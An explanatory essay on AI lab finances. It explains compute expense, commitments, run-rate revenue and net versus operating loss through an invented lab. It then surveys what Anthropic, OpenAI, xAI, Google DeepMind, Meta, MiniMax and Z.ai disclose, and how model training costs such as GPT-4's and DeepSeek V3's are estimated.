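# Should AI labs disclose their compute spending, revenue and training costs, and what would the figures reveal?

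## What figures are in question, and what does each one mean?

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent companies, while Google DeepMind is part of a much larger one. These labs spend heavily on compute, the computing done by specialised AI chips. People measure it in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or dollars. Epoch AI, a research group that follows the industry, reports in its data collection *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million.

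Outsiders have pieced together most of these figures from leaks, estimates and labs' voluntary announcements. Anthropic disclosed its accounts in October 2026 in *Anthropic's Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Several writers want more disclosure, but not all want the same figures. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) asks labs to publish how much computation they used to train their models. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) asks for revenue and costs per token, the small piece of text or other data by which Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales. A lab could fully meet either request without meeting the other.

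### A dollar's way through a lab

Harbor, an invented lab, earns $10 billion from customers in one year and has $14 billion of expenses. Investors and lenders cover the difference. Of the $14 billion, $12 billion pays for chip time and $2 billion for staff and everything else.

Harbor's researchers use much of the chip time for experiments. They try out methods, generate data and train models that the lab never releases. Once they settle on a design, they start the final training run, the long computation that produces the released model. Research compute includes all of this work and costs Harbor $8 billion, of which final training runs take only $0.5 billion. The other $4 billion of Harbor's compute spending is for inference compute, which runs finished models for customers. The revenue from those customers, along with the investment it attracts, pays for more chips.

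*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts 2025 spending on research compute at $8.3 billion for OpenAI and $4.1 billion for Anthropic. At each lab, that was more than ten times the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models it released that year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 42% of its 2025 expenses on research compute, 28% on inference and 30% on staff and other costs, but it calls these shares somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. Figures for two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, are firmer because both published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. For parts of 2025, research compute made up 45% of expenses at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai, while inference made up 12% and 3%.

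Research and serving are harder to separate than Harbor's accounts suggest. Labs also run finished models for their own purposes, such as writing code or producing training data, and that work belongs with research compute. Some serving also earns no money. OpenAI spent $8.0 billion on inference in 2025, but only $4.5 billion of that went to serving paying users.

### Four families of figures

Training-cost breakdowns show how much a model cost to make and how much of that went to the final run, the experiments before it, data and staff. Researchers disagree about which of these to count, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends itemised reports partly for that reason. For Harbor, "the cost of training" could truthfully mean $0.5 billion or $8 billion, depending on which items are counted.

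Figures on compute use measure computing work rather than money. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A lab's whole computing capacity is easier to express in chips or electrical power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference. How a lab divides its capacity among those uses is a separate figure, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to track.

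Another group of figures compares revenue with investment. The simplest is revenue per dollar of compute, which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure cost in the same period. Anthropic calls this ratio "compute efficiency", and Sacra, an investor research site, reports that it was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. The costs include more than serving customers, so the ratio is not a profit margin on sales. Harbor earns 83 cents in revenue per dollar spent on all compute but $2.50 per dollar spent on inference compute, so its business looks very different depending on which figure a reader sees.

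The last group of figures is each lab's revenue growth, which an industry total can misrepresent. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual pace of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Without separate figures, nobody could tell this change in shares from faster growth at each company.

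### Pairs that are easy to confuse

Much confusion about lab finances comes from taking one real number for another. Harbor's year shows how far apart they can be.

| Smaller figure | Larger figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute expense this year: $12 billion | Compute commitments: $120 billion | 10 times |
| This year's expense for Harbor's own chips: $2 billion | Capital expenditure on those chips: $10 billion | 5 times |
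| Annual revenue: $10 billion | Run-rate revenue in December: $24 billion | 2.4 times |
| Operating loss: $4 billion | Net loss: $24 billion | 6 times |
| $0.5 billion of time on older chips: 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $0.5 billion of time on newer chips: 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 times |

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease capacity in the future. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic typically signs 12 to 18 months ahead, and they compare it to an airline that leases aircraft and must pay once the planes arrive, whether or not it fills the seats. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the company's commitments at $895.4 billion. That is nearly 48 times its compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026, which Sacra puts at $18.8 billion. A headline such as Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute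 bill looms over IPO* (2026) makes it easy to forget that most of the capacity has yet to arrive.

**Expense and capital expenditure.** Capital expenditure is money paid for things that last, such as chips and buildings. An expense is the part of a cost that accountants deduct from one period's revenue. Harbor paid $10 billion for chips at the start of the year and expects them to last five years, so $2 billion counts as an expense this year. The rest of its compute expense this year is $10 billion in rent. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate.

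Two labs with identical chips can therefore report different expenses. Until recently Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that such leases appear in the accounts more like an investment, with the cost spread over time. Adding up spending across the industry can also count the same hardware twice, because when a cloud company buys chips and a lab rents them, both the purchase and the rent pay for those chips.

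**Run-rate revenue** is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. OpenAI's $2 billion a month, reported in Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*, gives a run rate of about $24 billion, which is what it would earn if that pace held for a year. The same article puts Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 at about $9 billion, but the company's revenue for that year was $4.6 billion. The faster a lab grows, the wider this gap gets. Run rates are also not a standard accounting measure. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary, notes that companies usually annualise recent revenue but sometimes use recent bookings (orders) instead.

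It is possible to work backwards from run rates to a year's revenue, if growth was steady. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* does this by drawing an exponential curve between the reported run rates and adding up the area beneath it. With a run rate of R₀ at the start of the year and R₁ at the end,

annual revenue = (R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁ / R₀).

Harbor began its year at a run rate of $3 billion and ended it at $24 billion. The formula gives 21 divided by the natural logarithm of 8, or about $10 billion.

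**Operating profit** is revenue minus the costs of running the business. **Net profit** also includes interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial contracts. For a private company whose valuation is rising fast, those changes can outweigh everything else. Harbor, for example, once borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. When its valuation rose during the year, the shares it owes became worth $20 billion more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

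Something similar happened at Anthropic on a larger scale. Over the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.3 billion and a net loss of $104.0 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly trace $94.3 billion of the net loss to convertible notes and similar contracts, with no cash paid out. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the same period. All three numbers are correct, but the operating loss and the cash figure are the better starting point for judging whether the business covers its costs.

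The same spending can buy different amounts of compute. Harbor rents chips at $2 an hour, so the $0.5 billion for its final training runs buys 250 million chip-hours. If each chip-hour yields 10¹⁸ useful operations, the total is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips that do four times the work at the same rent would give 10²⁷ FLOP. Rents also vary. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute priced well above its long-term contracts.

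A model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve. As one simple gauge, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Forecasters often multiply physical training compute by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year to get effective compute. If Harbor's methods are ten times as efficient as in the base year, its 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP count as 2.5 × 10²⁷.

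### Who would see the figures, and what for

A lab could disclose its figures to the public, to investors, to regulators or to a small group of vetted researchers, and the right level of detail may differ for each. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals, and that labs share some sensitive measures only with outside auditors. Investors already get figures from the S-1, though Strauss and O'Reilly argue that it still does not let them judge whether Anthropic's computing capacity will earn a return.

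Forecasters mostly want to know how fast AI will improve and what could slow it. Ritchie and colleagues divide the sources of progress into compute and know-how. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so progress that depends on ever more compute may run into limits. Progress from better know-how faces no such physical bottleneck and could leave governments little time to react. Separating the two requires knowing how much compute went into each model, but outside estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Forecasters are also interested in revenue, which Todd calls a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game and because it pays for more compute.

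Some forecasters look for signs that AI is taking over AI research in how labs divide their research budgets. One measure is the capital share, the fraction of research spending that goes to compute and equipment instead of people. If Harbor pays its researchers $1 billion and spends $8 billion on research compute, its capital share is 89%. The meaning of a change in that share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily one input can replace another as their relative price changes. If compute became 10% cheaper relative to researchers, Harbor would use about 10% more compute per researcher with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity near zero, it would hardly change the mix, and a shortage of either input would hold up the work. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly list the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and inference as one of the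 biggest unknowns that labs could help settle.

Economists share that interest, but many begin by asking whether the investment will pay off. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, found that several independent estimates were close together. By these estimates, the companies building AI infrastructure would need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify their spending, or about five to six times what they make now. The estimates depend on judgements about how quickly equipment loses value and how revenue will grow, and a lab's accounts could help with both.

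What would people learn from fuller figures that they cannot already work out? Is that knowledge valuable enough to justify making labs disclose the figures, either publicly or only to a few people?

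## What do the leading labs publish about their money and compute?

What a lab publishes depends mostly on who owns it. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts, so Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai have published theirs. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group belong to listed companies with other large businesses, and their costs appear within the parent companies' accounts. OpenAI is still private and publishes what it chooses, though other people have published more about its finances.

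The figures also differ in how reliable they are. An outside accounting firm has checked audited figures against the company's records. Unaudited figures in SEC filings haven't been fully checked in this way, but the company can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. When a lab announces a figure in a blog post, it can choose the definition and stop publishing the figure the following year. A leaked figure may be accurate, but readers have to trust whoever obtained it and rarely get the notes that explain it.

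### Anthropic

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1 in June 2026 and published the filing on 26 October. It contained audited annual accounts and unaudited results up to the end of June, but not results for the third quarter, which had ended 26 days earlier. Some critics thought Anthropic had left these out to hide weak results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found this implausible because full statements take longer than 26 days to prepare. He expected the third-quarter results in the next amendment, which included them when it was published on 2 November.

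Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. During 2025, quarterly revenue rose from $376 million in the first quarter to about $790 million in the second, $1.4 billion in the third and roughly $2 billion in the fourth. The second- and fourth-quarter figures are calculated from the growth rate and the annual total. Revenue was much larger in the first three quarters of 2026.

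| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $974 million profit |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Strauss and O'Reilly report that the expense rose 64% from the first quarter to the second, so each quarter's amount can be calculated from the total. For the third quarter, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts the expense at 58% of revenue. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar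 of revenue at the start of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, so the third-quarter increase reversed a small part of that decline.

Anthropic attributes that quarter's operating loss mainly to the $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own adjusted margin, which also leaves out pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%. The adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

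Investors had already seen some of these figures. Before the amendment, Bloomberg reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Anthropic later filed revenue within 1% of that figure and a margin four percentage points higher.

**The net loss.** Anthropic's $104.0 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about three times its revenue. Most of the loss arose because the company has to revalue its convertible notes every quarter, and the shares it owes noteholders had become more valuable. These revaluations produced paper losses of $72.4 billion in the first half of the year and about $22 billion in the third quarter. Parekh traces another $8.8 billion in the first half to revaluing agreements under which investors would buy notes. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the company earned $2.4 billion in interest over the nine months, more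 than enough to cover its operating loss. The paper losses do reflect a real effect on other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once noteholders receive their shares. The revaluations stop when the notes become shares, and Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line.

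Anthropic's October filing listed about $800 billion of commitments. A week later, Rijo found $895.4 billion in the amendment, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure and spread over roughly two decades. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The commitment to Google's cloud business alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in that week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments beyond the $895.4 billion, which would bring the sum to more than $1 trillion.

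In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) stresses that the obligations bind the company while its customers are free to leave. How much Anthropic could cancel if demand fell depends on the terms of its contracts, such as exit fees and the right to delay a delivery. When Strauss and O'Reilly wrote in early November, Anthropic had not filed its contracts for buying computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so outsiders could see the size of the commitments more easily than how firm they were. Williams (2026), who read all 421 pages of the S-1, writes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company's position is good for now, but that its annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

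The compute expense in the table is a single total that covers both developing models and serving them. Forecasters would like to divide it, and they can get a clue from a widely noticed margin figure. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo's article about the S-1 for the news site The Information, cites an 85% margin, which leaves 15 cents of cost for each dollar of revenue. But Anthropic spent 48 cents per dollar on compute and infrastructure even in its best quarter, so the 85% margin must leave out at least two thirds of that expense.

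Research compute is the cost most likely to be missing from the 85% margin. In September, *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) described an 80% margin that excluded the cost of training models. If the 85% margin uses the same definition, serving customers took at most $1.7 billion of the second quarter's $5.6 billion, and most of the rest went to research. That split is at least consistent with Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, based on press reports, which put research at about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. However, the split depends on a guess about how the margin is defined and should not be treated as a figure from Anthropic's accounts.

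Strauss and O'Reilly found that Anthropic's filing omits the number of tokens its models processed for customers, as well as its revenue and cost per token. Without the token count, outsiders can't fully separate growth in use from changes in price. According to the amendment, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so higher usage and other factors must have added about $6 billion.

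Anthropic also does not report how much of the capacity it has contracted for has arrived or is in use. Readers can see that it spent $9.9 billion on compute in a quarter, but not whether the machines were fully used. If many were idle, Anthropic could serve more customers at little extra cost; otherwise, it would need more hardware to grow.

The remaining gap is in Anthropic's dealings with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power and offer Claude to their own customers through their cloud marketplaces. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through those marketplaces. The filing gives Anthropic's future commitments to several suppliers, but not what it has paid each of these three companies or earned through each. It is therefore hard to tell how much Anthropic depends on any one of them, or how much of the money it pays a partner comes back as sales.

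Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Listed companies in the United States have to report every quarter, so Anthropic will continue to publish the figures in the table. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives an offer price of $83 and an opening price of $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

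### OpenAI

OpenAI may publish similar accounts soon. It filed for a share offering on 8 June 2026, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), and Parekh expects the listing in 2027. But companies can keep a draft registration confidential until shortly before they sell shares, so the public has not yet learned anything from the filing.

OpenAI's announcements are mostly about scale. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Power is a useful measure because chips need it to run, and outsiders can compare it with permits and satellite images of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion, so 1.9 gigawatts would represent about $72 billion of buildings and equipment. This is a rough guide, since OpenAI rents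 much of its capacity and older chips cost less. The power figure also doesn't show how OpenAI divides its machines between research and customers.

The best view of OpenAI's finances comes from a leak. The writer Ed Zitron obtained the company's audited accounts for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures:

- revenue of $13.07 billion
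- costs of $34 billion
- an operating loss of $20.92 billion
- a net loss of $60.4 billion

OpenAI therefore spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Only scattered reports cover 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record* cites The Information for OpenAI's first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion, which would put it about $1 billion ahead of Anthropic.

According to the leak, close to half of OpenAI's costs, and about 81% of its cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its products), went to Microsoft. Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing. Anthropic has published no such breakdown of its past payments, in its filing or elsewhere.

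Microsoft's filings provide a further but weak check on OpenAI's losses. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has to include its share of OpenAI's profits or losses in its own results. In the quarter from July to September 2025, this reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Dividing by 27% suggests that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion that quarter, but Microsoft's stake was closer to 32.5% before OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, which would put the loss at about $9.5 billion.

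Neither answer reveals much about the cost of running OpenAI, because Microsoft's share is a share of the net result, which includes items such as revaluations. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was almost three times its operating loss, so these items can easily outweigh the cost of chips and staff. In the following quarter, Microsoft recorded a gain of about $7.6 billion on OpenAI because the reorganisation changed the accounting value of its stake. Dividing that gain by 27% would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had made a quarterly profit of about $28 billion.

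Microsoft's contracts are easier to interpret. The company reported a backlog of $625 billion in signed commercial contracts at the end of 2025 and said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it. That implies OpenAI had committed roughly $280 billion to a single supplier. Like Anthropic's commitments to Google and Broadcom, this is future spending.

### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX's accounts are now public because it listed its shares in June 2026, raising $75 billion. The accounts also cover launches and a satellite internet network, so the company's overall revenue and profit are a poor guide to xAI's.

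Augment notes that a reported contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) for xAI's computing capacity first surfaced in SpaceX's filing, months before Anthropic published anything. A full quarter's payments would come to $3.75 billion, more than a third of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense from July to September. Counting the chips in xAI's data centres would overstate how much compute xAI's own researchers can use, because Anthropic rents some of them.

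The same problem is larger at Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, publishes audited annual accounts and unaudited quarterly ones, and reported capital expenditure of about $91 billion for 2025. That money bought servers and data centres for search, advertising and YouTube as well as for Google DeepMind, and for cloud customers such as Anthropic. Alphabet reports the results of its cloud business separately, but it puts the cost of developing its general AI models into a category called "Alphabet-level activities", together with various corporate costs. It publishes the total for that category but not how much of it paid for Gemini, Google's main family of models.

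Gemini's revenue is just as hard to isolate. People pay for Gemini through subscriptions and cloud contracts, but Google also uses it to improve search, where the benefit appears as advertising income. Even Google might struggle to work out how much of that income is due to Gemini.

Meta discloses even less about AI as a business. It splits its accounts between its apps, such as Facebook and Instagram, and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. Its capital expenditure in 2025 was about $72 billion, but the same servers can rank posts, choose advertisements or train a language model. Meta earns most of its return on AI through advertising, so there is no obvious revenue figure to compare with the cost.

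A parent company's audited accounts therefore do not guarantee useful figures about its lab. Alphabet's capital expenditure is a reliable measure of how much Alphabet is building, but it could be wrong by a very large factor as an estimate of Google DeepMind's budget. A rough leak about DeepMind itself would be more useful to outsiders for that purpose.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The most detailed public accounts come from two much smaller labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose prospectuses for their Hong Kong share listings itemise research and development costs.

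In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent about $180 million on research and development. About $142 million of that went to cloud computing related to training, more than two and a half times its revenue of about $53 million. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research and development, including 1.1 billion yuan, or roughly $160 million, on computing.

Compute thus made up 70% to 80% of the research budget at both labs, with staff and other costs making up the rest. Forecasters want figures like these from OpenAI and Anthropic.

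The Chinese figures are weak evidence of what larger labs do. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in a single quarter of 2026 was about 70 times what MiniMax spent on training compute in nine months. A small lab with few customers will spend a larger share on research, and its staff and chips may cost very different amounts from a larger lab's. But the prospectuses show that a company can publish its research compute spending in dollars and still complete a share sale.

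### Who publishes what

Only MiniMax and Z.ai publish both audited accounts and a separate figure for research compute. For the other labs, the table lists the closest available substitute.

| Lab | Source of the figures | Status | What they show about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | S-1 and amendments | Full years audited; 2026 quarters unaudited | Total expense and future commitments; research share only estimated |
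| OpenAI | Announcements | Announced | Power capacity by year |
| OpenAI | 2025 accounts | Audited, but leaked | Payments to Microsoft |
| OpenAI | Microsoft's filings | Indirect | Backlog of contracts with Microsoft |
| xAI | SpaceX's filings | Part of a larger company's accounts | Reported contract to supply Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's filings | Full years audited; quarters unaudited | Capital expenditure for all of Alphabet |
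| Meta | Meta's filings | Full years audited; quarters unaudited | Capital expenditure for all of Meta |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong prospectus | Audited | Training compute as a separate cost |
| Z.ai | Hong Kong prospectus | Audited | Research computing as a separate cost |

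## How should the cost of training a model be counted?

MiniMax and Z.ai published what they spend on research compute, but not what any single model cost. To estimate a model's cost from that spending, an analyst has to decide which work to count toward the model and how to value an hour of chip time. Either decision can change the estimate severalfold.

### Where to draw the line

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful example because researchers have estimated its training cost in several ways. Most of the figures below come from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The rental-price figure is from Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

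| What the figure counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final training run: the hardware's loss of value, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Final training run at cloud rental prices | $79 million |
| Hardware's loss of value over all of development, including experiments | $90 million |
| All of development, with electricity and research staff | About $140 million to $190 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

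The cost of the final training run alone is the right figure for comparing training methods, because it measures how much computing a finished method needs. It leaves out the work of developing the method.

A wider count adds experiments, failed runs and testing. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes trying four candidates for one setting in one stage of training. Each ran on 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues had little evidence on the size of this work, so they assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The developers of OPT-175B, a model from Meta, had earlier put their total at roughly twice the largest run. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, about 63% of the compute went to smaller versions.

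Research staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, or 19% to 33% if pay in shares is excluded. The range in the table comes from their finding that hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total. They did not include the cost of acquiring data. The staff share seems slightly smaller at MiniMax and Z.ai, where compute took 70% to 80% of the research budget.

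When a lab owns its hardware, it has to count a share of the hardware's cost toward each model it trains. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million but kept most of its value when training ended, so charging the full amount to GPT-4 would overstate the model's cost. Leaving the hardware out would treat it as free. The full $800 million still matters to a newcomer who can't rent the machines and has to find the money before training starts.

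OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News. That is consistent with most of the figures in the table, depending on what Altman was counting. OpenAI has never published a breakdown.

### Two prices for the same hour

Even a lab that knows exactly how many chip-hours a run took has to put a price on them. The cloud-price method uses the going rent:

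cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour.

The depreciation method starts from what the hardware cost to buy. Chips lose value as better ones come out, and the method charges the run for the value they lose while they are training the model. Cottier and colleagues assume a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. Their formula is

cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10,

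where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Electricity is extra.

Harbor, the invented lab, used 250 million chip-hours for its final runs, which cost $500 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Suppose Harbor had instead bought the chips for $40,000 each, including a share of servers and networking, and started training a year after buying them, when each chip was worth about $29,000. The formula then gives $1.07 per chip-hour, or roughly $270 million plus electricity, for the same work.

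Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap in real cases, where costs based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average as those based on depreciation. The gap was much larger for Google's Gemini Ultra, which cost $30 million based on depreciation but $192 million according to the AI Index. Google designs its own chips, which Cottier and colleagues estimate cost it only about $5,000 each, so public rental prices are a poor guide to what Google pays.

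They recommend depreciation for frontier models because large labs usually own their hardware or negotiate private discounts. But their version leaves out data-centre buildings and the cost of idle chips, so it tends to give a low figure. The choice of method matters less for trends, since costs grew 2.4-fold a year by depreciation and 2.5-fold by cloud prices.

### How much of the spending goes to final runs?

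A multiplier of about two may be reasonable to cover one model's own experiments, but it is much too low to cover everything a company spends on research compute.

The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. It starts from documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September, which journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research bill spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which would mean OpenAI had spent $2 billion on research computing. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of research compute. If OpenAI spread the bill over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

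The documents did not give the cost of final runs, so Epoch AI estimated the cost for each model that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to March 2025. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the estimated total. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, with a middle value of about $390 million. The other models brought the total to roughly $500 million, or a tenth of research compute spending.

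That estimate could be far off without changing the main result. Even if GPT-4.5's final run had cost $1.2 billion, it would have been only about a quarter of the $5 billion. The investor documents are a more serious weakness, since they included projections for the last three months of the year and did not show how OpenAI separated training from research.

Denain and Wu (2026) made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, this time taking the research totals from the companies' prospectuses. They estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's FLOP, and matched spending to models released a quarter later because labs pay for training before release.

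| Lab and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers only the computing it bought from others, not its own machines. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars measured here.

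At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, most research compute went to something other than final training runs. The three companies differ in country, business and size, with OpenAI spending more than twenty times as much as either of the others, so the pattern is not peculiar to OpenAI. But three companies are too few to establish a normal ratio that could be applied to others, such as Google DeepMind. The figures also don't settle whether followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. If they do, final runs should take a larger share of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai than at OpenAI, but only MiniMax clearly fits that prediction.

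The ratio may also change as labs grow. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found a similar gap at OpenAI and Anthropic for 2025, but OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is seven times its 2024 total.

### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a model called V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its training time as 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips: 2.664 million for the main stage, 119,000 to extend the length of text it could handle and 5,000 for the finishing stages. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that comes to $5.576 million.

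In the next sentence, DeepSeek notes that this total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes part of a design to see whether it was helping.) The total also leaves out the cost of staff and of buying data. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that DeepSeek did not rent the servers, so the rent is hypothetical.

Two checks support DeepSeek's figure, which some people suspected was too low. Epoch AI calculated from the model's size and training data that the main stage needed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have done that in 55 days at 23% of their top speed. That rate is low, so the reported figure looks high, if anything. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The paper's dollar estimate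 was only $2.9 million because it priced each chip-hour at little more than half of DeepSeek's $2.

Outsiders could make these checks because DeepSeek had published the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose such details for several of their largest models, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026).

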